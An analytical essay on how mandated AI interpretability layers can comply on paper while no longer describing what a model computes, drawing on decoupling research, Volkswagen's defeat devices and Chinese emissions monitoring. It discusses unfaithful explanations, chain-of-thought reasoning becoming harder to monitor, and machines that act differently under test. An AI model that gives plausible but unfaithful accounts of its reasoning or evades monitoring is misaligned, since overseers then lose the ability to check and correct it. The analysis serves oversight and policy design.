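# Ceremonial Compliance with Laws That Require Built-In AI Interpretability

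## What a built-in interpretability layer is and how compliance with it can become ceremonial

An interpretability layer is a part of an AI system meant to show people, in terms they understand, what led to an output. A law could require developers to build one into their models. Compliance with such a law becomes ceremonial when the developer installs the layer and it produces explanations, but those explanations do not describe how the model reaches its outputs.

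An imaginary lender scores loan applications with a neural network. The law requires reasons with every score, so the loan officer's screen shows two bars, "income" and "debts". But the score depends largely on the applicant's postcode. Two people with the same salary and debts who live a mile apart get different answers, while the officer sees nearly identical screens for both. An inspector will find the interpretability layer installed, switched on and easy to read.

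Postcodes can stand in for things a lender is not allowed to consider. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) uses "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" as a model sentence for the topic. This substitution can be hard to see from outside. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) compares two banks whose approvals show no association with race. One picks postcodes in a way unrelated to race, while the other computes a predictor of race from postcodes partway through and uses it in the decision. Telling the two apart requires access to the classifier's code.

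Something similar happens in deployed models. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three language models the same symptoms with different ZIP codes. Gemini Flash's answers shifted with the income level of the area, even for ZIP codes that are not nationally known, while Claude Sonnet's and GPT-5.4-mini's did not. Three models provide little evidence about AI in general, but the result shows that an audit that checks only stated attributes can pass a model that infers them from an address.

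### What the network computes

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. The lender's network takes in an application as a list of numbers, such as income, debts and a code for the postcode. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Doing this many times with different weights produces a new list of numbers, and the network then repeats the procedure on that list. The lists between the input and the output are the model's internal states, also called activations. Language models work on the same principle. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the model turns words into long lists of numbers and then produces words again at the end. The weights come from training, in which a program adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs better match known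 answers, which in the lender's case are records of which past borrowers repaid.

The last step turns the final internal state into an output score, or logit. If *h* is the final internal state and *W_y* is the list of weights belonging to output *y*, then

ℓ_y = h₁W_y₁ + h₂W_y₂ + … + h_dW_y_d

where *d* is the length of the list. For a yes-or-no question such as "will this person repay?", a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), converts the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 2 means about 88%. A language model computes one logit for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary, and together these set the odds of what it writes next.

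Neither the internal state nor the logit can serve as an explanation as it stands. The internal state has no labels. Its 412th entry might be 0.37, but nothing in training gave that entry a single meaning, and it probably has several. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarizes the usual account, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has numbers to hold them, so each number takes part in a great many features. The logit has a clear meaning, but it is a total, and a low total could come from a poor income and a good postcode or from a good income and a poor postcode.

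### Three kinds of layer a law might require

A concept layer sits inside the model, between the internal state and the output. It expresses the internal state as amounts of named concepts, and the model computes its output from those amounts. The company Guide Labs built a language model, Steerling-8B, around such a layer. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* writes the logit as

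ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is what concept *c* contributes to output *y*, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the lender's logit for one applicant is −1.0, a repayment probability of about 27%, made up of +0.3 for income, +0.1 for debts and −1.4 of residual. Both bars on the screen are correct, but they point towards approval, and without the residual they would give a probability of about 60%. The refusal is due entirely to the residual, which the screen leaves out.

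A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. A law could require developers to keep that text and keep it legible. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the conditions for relying on it. The text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must match the computation the model performed. The lender's model, for example, would write a paragraph weighing salary against loan size. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a written derivation like this may be a valid way to reach the answer but not the way the model reached it.

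An attached module is a separate component that produces reasons for what the main model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the simplest version, in which developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote. Our lender could train one on ten years of loan officers' letters. The generator would learn to write that the applicant's income was low relative to existing debts, because that is what loan officers write.

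*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a much more sophisticated module built by Anthropic researchers. One adapted copy of the model turns an activation into a few fragments of English. Another copy rebuilds the activation from the English alone, and training rewards the first copy according to how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. In Anthropic's Claude models, the rebuilt activations capture roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

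Šekrst and Geld object that this test shows only that a description carries enough information to pick out the activation. A description can do that even if it is false about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list confabulation among the method's limits, and they used other methods to support their case studies. Šekrst and Geld worry more about people who later read the descriptions. A regulator who has heard that the tool reveals a model's true thoughts may treat its output as testimony, or clear the model of wrongdoing when the tool reports nothing.

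### Built-in and after-the-fact explanation

All three kinds of layer are built into the system, whereas researchers apply most explanation tools to a finished model to try to work out what it is doing. The argument against relying on those tools is that ordinary training never produced the structure they look for. A common one is the probe, a small classifier that tries to detect a concept in the model's internal states. If a probe finds "income" there, the information is present, but Guide Labs stresses that the model may ignore it completely. Adebayo (2024) gives a more vivid demonstration in *Interpretable Intelligence*. Fifteen popular methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture still produce plausible-looking highlights after the last layer of an image-recognition model is randomized. Adebayo runs Guide Labs, which sells the alternative, so some caution is warranted, but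 I would not doubt the experiment much.

"Built-in" is ambiguous in a statute. It can mean that the layer ships with the product, or that the output has to pass through the layer. The lender's letter-writing module is built in only in the first sense, since removing it would not change any score. A concept layer is on the path to the output, but a large residual lets the model bypass it. A chain of thought is harder to classify. Its text is fed back into the model and so affects the answer, but what the words mean to a reader may have little to do with how they affect it. Even for its own design, Guide Labs promises answers to specified questions about an output and disclaims general transparency of the whole model.

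### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the two and note that an explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least give the judge a reason to question it.

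The lender's screen is highly plausible, since income and debts are what a sensible person would expect a loan decision to rest on. To find out whether it is faithful, someone has to change something and watch. Guide Labs turns this into a condition. Let Δℓ be the change in the logit when a tester alters one of the layer's variables, and let Δ̂ℓ be the change the explanation predicts in advance. The explanation agrees with the model if

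|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

for some tolerance ξ that the tester has fixed. If the lender's screen implies that a higher salary would add 0.9 to the logit, and the real change is 0.1, the explanation is off by 0.8. The alteration also has to be of a kind the model met in training, because otherwise the tester learns only how the model behaves on strange inputs.

Passing such a test is good evidence of faithfulness, but not proof. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Plausibility is much easier to check, because an inspector only has to look at the screen. If a law doesn't specify a method of checking, inspectors will tend to use this one.

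### Deception, neglect and drift

Ceremonial compliance means meeting a rule's visible requirements while the activity the rule was meant to govern goes on unchanged. The idea comes from the sociology of organizations. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) described how schools, hospitals and firms adopt the structures that society expects of them but keep those structures apart from the daily work, which they called decoupling. They described the confidence and good faith that ceremony generates as "in no way fraudulent", and did not present their account as a theory of cheating.

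Later fieldwork found that firms can fail to carry out their policies either deliberately or without planning to. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with executives and outside stakeholders to learn why some carried out their social-responsibility policies and others only announced them. Where outsiders could not see inside a firm, managers who failed to follow through tended to do so deliberately, based on how they saw their interests. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed about how to respond, the gap between policy and practice emerged without anyone planning it.

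For an interpretability layer, the unplanned gap can arise in two quite different ways, which leaves three cases.

- Deception: the lender knows that postcode drives the score and designs the screen to hide it.
- Neglect: the lender buys an explanation module, checks that text appears on the screen, and never asks whether the text is true. The layer may have been unfaithful from its first day.
- Drift: the layer was faithful at launch and came loose later. The lender retrains every month on new repayment data and keeps whichever version predicts best. If postcode helps prediction, each round can move a little more of the work out of "income" and "debts" and into the residual. Every engineer involved was doing the job properly.

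The inspector sees the same screen whether the lender is lying or has failed to notice drift, but the remedies differ. Fines may deter lying but do little about unnoticed drift. A single test before launch would also miss the drift, because the layer would pass at that point.

Drift is also the case for which AI already offers some direct evidence. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that readable reasoning might not survive heavier use of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, when the reward depends only on the final answer, because such a reward does not favour legible English. They also warned that developers who use the reasoning text to find and fix faults in training may, over many training runs, end up selecting for text that does not reveal faults. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially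 harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, and Davies and Bearman record similar, milder concerns from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These reports are better evidence of the decline than of its cause. Press reports attributed part of Astra's change to a new architecture, which would make that part a design decision rather than drift, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

### The central question, and why it is partly a forecast

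How could an interpretability layer stop describing what the model computes but still satisfy the law that requires it, and what would help people notice this, test for it and make it less likely?

Laws that require built-in interpretability are still largely proposals, so any account of compliance with them has to be partly a forecast. Existing rules mostly require enough transparency for some purpose and leave the method to the developer, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026). Proposals go further. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international treaties to keep readable reasoning in advanced models. One of the three writes in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that a government could require a monitorable chain of thought in every sufficiently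 advanced model, or refuse to buy models without one. For now, even disclosing how monitorable a model is remains voluntary.

The same post reports an informal survey of technical AI safety people. It asked how much efficiency developers might gain by giving up readable reasoning, by the time AI reaches roughly human-level generality. The middle estimate was tenfold, and the answers varied enormously. These are guesses by a handful of people, and the true gain could be close to zero. But if the middle estimate is even roughly right, a law requiring readable reasoning would give developers a strong incentive to keep the text and move the reasoning elsewhere.

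Otherwise the forecast must rely on organizational theory, the record of earlier mandates for other machines, and experiments with models whose builders faced no such law. Any of these could mislead. Legislators might also learn from them and write a test of faithfulness into the statute from the start, and then the lender's two bars would not be enough. That test would have to work on a commercial model whose details the developer keeps private, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes such verification as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

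## How organizations adopt a rule without changing the work

Since the 1970s, organizational sociologists have studied rules that change an institution's paperwork and little else, beginning with schools. Westphal and Zajac (2001) recount in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* that Meyer and Rowan used research on education to develop the idea of decoupling. Schools' official standards and procedures appeared to meet government mandates but had little to do with daily teaching.

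### Legitimacy, conflict and the avoidance of inspection

Meyer and Rowan ask why organizations keep adding formal structure, meaning departments, posts, and written policies and programmes. The usual explanation is that formal structure coordinates the work, but researchers kept finding that it often doesn't, because staff break the rules, decisions go unimplemented, and inspections are too vague to coordinate much.

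Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt formal structures because doing so earns approval. People take for granted that a properly run organization has certain parts, such as a safety department or a research unit, whether or not anyone has shown that those parts work. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs myths. Conforming to them gives an organization legitimacy, which helps it get funding and shields it from questions about its conduct, while an organization that doesn't conform looks negligent. One of their examples is econometric forecasts. Even if nobody in the company reads or believes the forecasts, they reassure investors, and managers can cite them as proof of prudence if the plan fails.

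Approved structures also get in the way of efficient work. A sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted procedure, and whether the treatment works matters less. A bus company must serve the required route even if the bus is empty. General rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources contradict one another. The lender from the previous section has the same trouble, because the law requires reasons that a loan officer can understand, while the network predicts repayment best when it can use any pattern in the data, including postcodes.

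An organization in this position could refuse the rule, but it would lose the approval. It could follow the rule rigidly and shut out outsiders whose demands conflict with it, but those outsiders would soon lose patience. It could admit that the structure doesn't fit the work, or promise reform, but either way it concedes that its present structure is inadequate. Decoupling the structure from the work avoids all these problems, as long as nobody compares the two.

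In practice, managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely at what they do. Goals become vague, and data on results disappear. On this account, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

Inspection would put the gap between the rule and the work on record. It also damages morale by implying that somebody might not be acting in good faith. Organizations therefore keep inspections few and ceremonial. Outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, because checking them is more trouble and makes the relationship less stable. A small AI regulator with many developers to license would have the same reasons to accept a certificate that an interpretability layer is present.

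Decoupling is harder where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars with high school graduates. Customers and governments can inspect each car and sue the manufacturer over it, but a graduate is harder to discredit. An AI model resembles both, because the lender can check its predictions against repayment records but has no comparable record of the model's true reasons to check the explanations against. So the lender would probably control accuracy tightly and explanations loosely, even if it cared about both.

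Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with illustrations and listed hypotheses for others to test. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse than tightly run ones.

### Incentive plans without grants, buybacks without purchases

To test the theory, researchers needed a policy whose adoption and use they could count. James Westphal and Edward Zajac chose the long-term incentive plan, which pays a chief executive in shares or cash if the company meets performance goals over several years. Investors in the 1980s wanted such plans, but chief executives had less reason to, since the plans put more of their pay at risk. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted a plan and then used it little or not at all.

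Westphal and Zajac counted a company's adoption of a plan as symbolic if the company announced no grants under it. They later reported that, by this measure, companies never implemented 54% of the plans. Non-use was most common in firms with powerful chief executives and firms that had been performing badly. Early adopters more often wanted the plan to serve its purpose, while later adopters seem to have wanted the approval that came with having one.

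A follow-up study, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), used data on 408 companies and found that share prices tended to rise when a company announced a plan, even if it never made a grant. Companies with unused plans were also less likely to later make changes that would have weakened the chief executive, such as appointing a separate chair of the board, because the plans had reduced the pressure for them.

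The evidence that a plan was empty was public. Every firm in the sample that ever made grants announced them in the same shareholder document as the plan, so investors could see at once when they were missing. But investors could not easily know that a plan without grants at the start would stay that way. About half of these documents also explained that the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders'. Earlier work by the same two researchers had found no difference between plans with this explanation and plans without it, so the explanation was plausible but gave readers no information about the particular plan.

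The 2001 study examined share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to investors by purchasing its own stock. A board can announce a buyback without committing the company to buy anything. The study covered 412 large and medium-sized US firms from 1985 to 1991. These firms adopted 544 buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

For each year that a programme was open, Westphal and Zajac calculated

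implementation = shares bought that year ÷ shares available to buy under the programme that year

The average was 0.09, or 9% a year. A programme can run for several years, so that figure alone doesn't show that the programmes were symbolic. The question was which firms bought less than others.

Firms bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. The researchers measured this power with an index of the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', the share of directors who had joined since the chief executive took over, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Firms also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other firms that had left buybacks or incentive plans unfulfilled, and if they had left an incentive plan of their own unused. These effects were larger where the chief executive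 was powerful. The researchers took this as evidence that companies learn decoupling from one another and carry it from one policy to the next.

The effects were detectable but small. A one-point rise on the power index, about one standard deviation, was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in yearly implementation. A firm none of whose contacts had bought anything would score about two points lower than a firm whose contacts had all completed their programmes. Power and contacts help explain which firms decouple, but they would be poor predictors of whether a particular firm does.

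Companies can also have an innocent reason for not completing a buyback. A theoretical model summarized by CFA Institute (2016) predicts that badly undervalued companies will announce a buyback and never carry it out, because the announcement is enough to correct the price. But the Illinois News Bureau describes a study of more than 7,600 programmes announced between 1980 and 2000, in which financially distressed firms were less likely to follow through. Both accounts could be right about different firms. That innocent reason doesn't apply to an interpretability layer, because announcing that a loan decision has an explanation does nothing for the borrower if the explanation is false.

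Requiring companies to disclose what they did, rather than what they promised, may have helped. From January 2004, US regulators made companies report the shares they had bought back each quarter. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, tracked the 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the incentive plans give reason for caution, since investors rewarded empty plans even though the relevant facts were already in print.

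### Full compliance that misses the purpose

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that as demands for accountability and transparency spread, organizations came under growing pressure to do what their policies said. It distinguished two ways a rule can still fail. In policy-practice decoupling, the problem discussed so far, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose.

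Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) give an example of means-ends decoupling in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* To show donors that it managed money rationally, an international development charity's British head office introduced a count of beneficiaries. The Asian office had been good at small projects designed for local conditions, but these barely raised the count, so staff began copying projects that did. They avoided advocacy work because its beneficiaries were hard to count. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that anyone's health improved. "In the books it's a success story," the Asian director said, but added that for the staff it was a failure.

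No one at TDO ignored the policy. Under the older theory, staff would have filled in the forms and continued their projects, and the villages might have been better off. Ramoglou and colleagues attribute the change partly to declining public trust, which led to more auditing and to what the accounting scholar Michael Power called the audit society.

Whether the lender's two bars are a case of policy-practice or means-ends decoupling depends on how legislators write the statute. If it requires a faithful explanation and the lender shows the bars instead, the lender has broken the law, which is policy-practice decoupling. If it requires only an interpretability layer that displays the main factors in understandable terms, the lender may have fully complied. The loan officer still doesn't know why the applicant was refused, but this is means-ends decoupling, and there is nothing to prosecute.

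Responding with stricter rules and more inspectors can backfire, as Wijen (2014) explains in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*. An opaque field is one in which practices, causes and results are hard to understand and chart. Wijen's main case is voluntary sustainability standards. To make sure that a farm complies, the body that sets the standard needs concrete, uniform rules that an inspector can check. But farms differ, and a practice that protects the soil on one may do nothing on another. In a summary of the paper, Wijen says that the rigidity needed for compliance conflicts with the flexibility needed to deal with opacity. Enforcement that brings practice into line with policy can therefore make the practice less effective at achieving the policy's goals.

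Suppose a regulator requires named concepts to account for at least 90% of every loan score a neural network produces. An inspector can check that percentage, and the lender's engineers can train the network until it passes. But passing doesn't guarantee that the concept labelled "income" still means income, and neural networks are so opaque that this is hard to check. The lender now constantly uses a layer that was bad and unused before the rule, and that layer may be no more informative than it was.

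Wijen argues that standard-setters can make the trade-off less severe by getting people to adopt the goal as their own and by allowing specialized standards for particular niches within a wider system, and does not conclude that enforcement is pointless. The argument is conceptual, though, and Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) disputed the framework in their reply, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* Legislators need to know how large the trade-off is in the field they are regulating, and nobody has measured it for interpretability.

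Some researchers have applied these ideas to AI companies. In *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, Horneber (2025) reviewed earlier research to explain why many organizations struggle to carry out their responsible-AI commitments. The review found both kinds of decoupling, with some organizations adopting a policy but not implementing it and others implementing it without reaching its goals. Much depends on AI practitioners, who can push for new practices or protect existing ones. The review shows that the categories fit what researchers have described, but not how common either failure is.

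### How a firm's own structures become the legal standard

Decoupling matters more because courts can't be relied on to check whether an organization's formal structures change its work. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying why courts often failed to do this in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited job discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible measures, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other employers as legally required. Eventually judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked.

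Edelman called this the endogeneity of law, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organizations it regulates. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. An anti-harassment policy with a complaints procedure became a standard way to show such care. Edelman and colleagues later examined federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures.

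An organization can set up a compliance structure without changing how it makes decisions. Westphal and Zajac cite an earlier study in which Edelman and colleagues examined a small liberal arts college. Its affirmative action officer issued policy statements that satisfied the legal requirements while keeping discretion over hiring and promotion.

Meyer and Rowan wrote that powerful organizations try to build their own procedures into society's rules. Car manufacturers, for example, try to influence how judges define a car good enough to avoid liability. The same could happen with interpretability without any bad intent. The first statute might require lenders to give "meaningful explanations". A software company might then sell a screen with two to five labelled bars, which a trade association recommends and most lenders buy. If a refused applicant sued ten years later, the judge would have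 to decide what a meaningful explanation is, and everyone who testified would have been using the bars all that time.

This depends on the law being vague. A statute that defines a test leaves firms less room to supply their own definition, but the more exact and uniform the test, the more it runs into the problem Wijen describes. Legislators have to choose how much of each risk to accept, and they can revise a bad test more easily before a decade of practice builds up around it.

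### Rules that policymakers do not mean literally

Ramoglou and colleagues think that policymakers often don't want organizations to carry out their rules, although most of this research assumes they do. In what they call the institutional game, policymakers promote a practice while silently expecting organizations to adopt it only for show. For example, a development official knows that beneficiary counts are a poor guide to good work but asks for them because donors want numbers. The official trusts the field office to understand that it shouldn't take the request too seriously.

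The game works only between people who share enough background to recognize it. Recipients who lack that background take the ritual literally and rearrange their work around it. Ramoglou and colleagues call this an institutional accident, and they advise policymakers to be open about what they expect and why.

Unspoken expectations leave little evidence, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Ramoglou and colleagues also limit their claim to auditing and accounting practices that quantify organizational life, and exclude rules that express ethical commitments, which they think organizations should take seriously. An interpretability mandate could be either kind of rule. The duty to tell a refused borrower the true reason looks like an ethical commitment, while a required percentage of explained output looks much more like a beneficiary count.

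If a legislature passed an interpretability law mainly to be seen doing something about AI, and the developers understood this, both would expect a decorative layer. But the loan officer and the applicant would not share that understanding, and they would read the two bars as an explanation.

### When symbolic adoption becomes real

An organization that adopts a practice for show can later come to follow it. András Tilcsik's 2010 study, *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted a new budgeting method, though its officials still allocated money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, the agency brought in employees who knew the method. These employees believed in it, and as their influence grew, the actual allocations moved closer to what the method prescribed.

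Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate*, also from 2010, describes a rougher change at an American urban elementary school. A new principal began to enforce accountability rules that teachers had long been able to treat as a formality. Teachers' practice moved closer to the rules, but they lost autonomy they had relied on and no longer knew what was expected of them. The school went into turmoil. Hallett called the process recoupling.

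These case studies of two workplaces show that recoupling is possible, but not how often it happens. Meyer and Rowan hint at the same thing when they note that people who publicly commit themselves to a ceremonial structure often also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. The lender, for example, might hire an interpretability engineer so that the screen will pass inspection, and the engineer might start asking why two applicants with the same income and debts got different answers. Whether this affects lending decisions depends on whether the engineer can get the model changed.

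### The conditions that predict decoupling, applied to an interpretability mandate

These studies suggest conditions under which a rule is likely to change an organization's structure but not its work. Some of these conditions would hold for almost any interpretability mandate, and others depend on the law or the company.

- **The rule makes the work less efficient.** This depends on the layer. For the lender, the cost is whatever accuracy it loses by giving up postcodes. For chain of thought, the guesses in the informal survey described in the previous section suggest that the cost could be large. If someone builds a layer that costs nothing, this reason for decoupling disappears.
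- **Outsiders can see the structure but not the work.** This holds strongly. Anyone can look at the lender's screen, but the weights are private and, as they stand, unreadable.
- **The rule's goal is hard to measure and a competing goal is easy.** This also holds strongly, since the lender has repayment records for accuracy and nothing similar for faithfulness unless somebody pays for tests.
- **The people who would bear the cost control the implementation.** Among the buyback firms, these were chief executives with weak boards. At an AI company, the thing to find out is whether the person responsible for the layer can stop a release. Companies will differ on this, and the small effects in the buyback study are a reason not to expect too much from getting it right.
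- **The reward comes with adoption.** Share prices rose when companies announced incentive plans, before anyone could see results. If a developer gets its licence by showing that a layer exists, the mandate repeats this arrangement. A licence that lapses unless the layer keeps passing tests would weaken it.
- **Firms have practice at decoupling, or contacts who do.** AI developers hire from one another and may use the same lawyers and consultants, so a cheap way to satisfy the rule could spread quickly. The finding about late adopters is worrying too. A mandate brings in all the companies that had chosen not to build a layer voluntarily, and these are the ones least likely to want it for its own sake.
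- **The law leaves compliance undefined, or its authors expect little.** Legislators have the most control over this one. They can say what the layer is supposed to achieve and how someone would find out that it had failed.

None of these studies was about AI models, and no one has combined the seven conditions into a formula. A mandate that meets all of them could still work if enough engineers cared about it. But if a proposed law met most of them, it would be odd to assume faithful compliance by default.

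### From organizations to model internals

Deception and neglect, as defined in the previous section, are the kind of organizational problems these studies describe. Drift happens inside the model, even when the developer cares a great deal about faithfulness, so calling it decoupling is an analogy.

The analogy between an organization and a neural network is fairly good in some respects. The layer of approved concepts corresponds to the formal structure, and the rest of the network to the daily work. Training can favour routes around the approved concepts, much as employees find ways around an impractical rule. Crilly and colleagues point out that research on decoupling has two traditions, one about outsiders who turn a blind eye and the other about calculated deception by firms. The first applies more easily to an ordinary network, which can develop a gap between the layer and the rest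 of its computation simply because nobody measures or penalizes it.

The analogy fails on motives. The lender's network has no desire for legitimacy or fear for its position, and it cannot learn the benefits of decoupling by sitting on another company's board. The findings about power and contacts therefore apply to the people who build and buy the model, and cannot be used to predict which concept in a layer will stop matching its label.

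Recoupling, in which practice catches up with policy, does not carry over well to networks either. At the agency Tilcsik studied, it happened because new employees believed in the policy. A network will not develop a similar belief in its explanation layer, so to make the layer more faithful, somebody has to change the architecture, the data or what training rewards, and then check that the change worked.

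If the developer allows it, a tester can inspect the work of the lender's network much more directly than an accreditor can inspect teaching in a classroom. Meyer and Rowan thought that inspection damages organizations because it undermines the good faith they run on, but the network does not depend on good faith. The tester can also submit the same application a thousand times, changing only the postcode, and see what happens to the score, whereas nobody can rerun a school year with only one teacher replaced. The results can still mislead, because engineers can build a machine that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen's did with its diesel cars.

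## Required instruments that stopped describing the machine

Volkswagen's diesels belong with three other cases in which a law required a built-in part that would show or prove what a machine was doing. Coal power plants in China had to carry pollution monitors, European websites had to ask visitors before tracking them, and Georgia's voting machines had to print a ballot that voters could read. In each case, the required part could look right while the machine did something else. There is no sign that this has happened in Georgia, but the design allows it.

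### Emissions controls that worked in the test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emission limits. The certificate has traditionally been based on a laboratory test in which the car drives on rollers through a published schedule of speeds while equipment analyses the exhaust. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* states that the Clean Air Act prohibits making, selling or installing a device that intentionally circumvents the standards. Such a device is usually called a defeat device.

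Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cars passed in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, at up to 40 times the limit.

The gap came to light when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, tried to show European regulators that diesels built for the stricter US limits ran cleanly. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, it commissioned West Virginia University researchers to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers fitted the cars with portable test equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit many times over,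 while the BMW mostly stayed within it, so the equipment and diesel engines in general were unlikely to be the cause.

Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested repaired cars and still found the gap. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that the EPA and CARB then demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, put the number of affected US cars at nearly half a million. Volkswagen later gave a worldwide figure of about 11 million and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges.

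Regulators responded by making the test harder to recognize. EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under driving conditions outside the published schedule. In the European Union, new models have had to pass a test on public roads since September 2017, using portable equipment much like the West Virginia researchers'. The EU had begun work on this before the scandal, because researchers already knew that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. At first, the road test allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. It also covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car could in principle pollute more outside them, but these ranges include much more of ordinary driving than the laboratory test does.

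If an AI regulator published 500 sample loan applications and checked the lender's explanations on those, it would recreate the laboratory test. Even without cheating, the lender's engineers could adjust the interpretability layer until it passed on the samples and never learn that it fails on real customers' applications.

### Monitors in the chimney and readings from orbit

A continuous monitor ought to avoid this problem, since there is no separate test to prepare for. In 2007 China's environment ministry required certain plants, mainly heavy polluters, to install continuous emission monitors, and from the end of 2013 some 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites. Until July 2014, existing coal power plants could emit sulphur dioxide at up to 400 milligrams per cubic metre. The limit then fell to 200 in most places and 50 in "key regions", populous and badly polluted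 areas such as greater Beijing.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the monitors with a NASA satellite instrument whose readings no plant manager could alter. They had monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces. A satellite can't pick out one chimney in an industrial district, though, so the comparison used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometres. For the monitors and the satellite separately, they estimated

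E_it = αP_t + γ_iy + θ_m + X_itβ + ε_it

where E is the logarithm of the reading at plant *i* in month *t*. P is 0 before the July 2014 deadline and 1 after it, so α is the change that came with the deadline. The other terms remove whatever was peculiar to that plant in that year (γ), the season (θ) and, for the satellite, the weather (X), and ε is what remains unexplained.

Outside the key regions, monitor readings fell by 32.5% and satellite readings by 20.8%. The satellite figure should be smaller even if every monitor is accurate, because the satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby. In the key regions the monitors showed a larger fall, 51%, and the satellite showed no change at all. (These are changes in logarithms. In ordinary terms the 51% is a fall of about 40%.)

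Karplus and colleagues think the mismatch suggests misreporting. They also looked at plants whose data went missing, for 19 days on average, after the plants reported trouble with their control equipment. Once the deadline had passed, plants in the key regions had much better readings after these gaps than before them, while readings elsewhere changed little.

Another explanation is that plants moved production to boilers without monitors. Every reading could then be accurate, but the readings together would still be misleading. The lender's two bars were misleading in the same way when both were correct but the residual decided the refusal.

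The key-region result is less solid than the contrast makes it look. It rests on 190 monthly observations, which works out to seven or eight plants, and the satellite estimate is consistent with a real fall of up to about 18%. Some plants there also used their monitors as the law intended, publishing evidence of their own violations. By the monitors' readings, compliance in the key regions dropped from 100% of hours to around half when the new limit took effect, and nearly half the plants still hadn't complied in June 2016.

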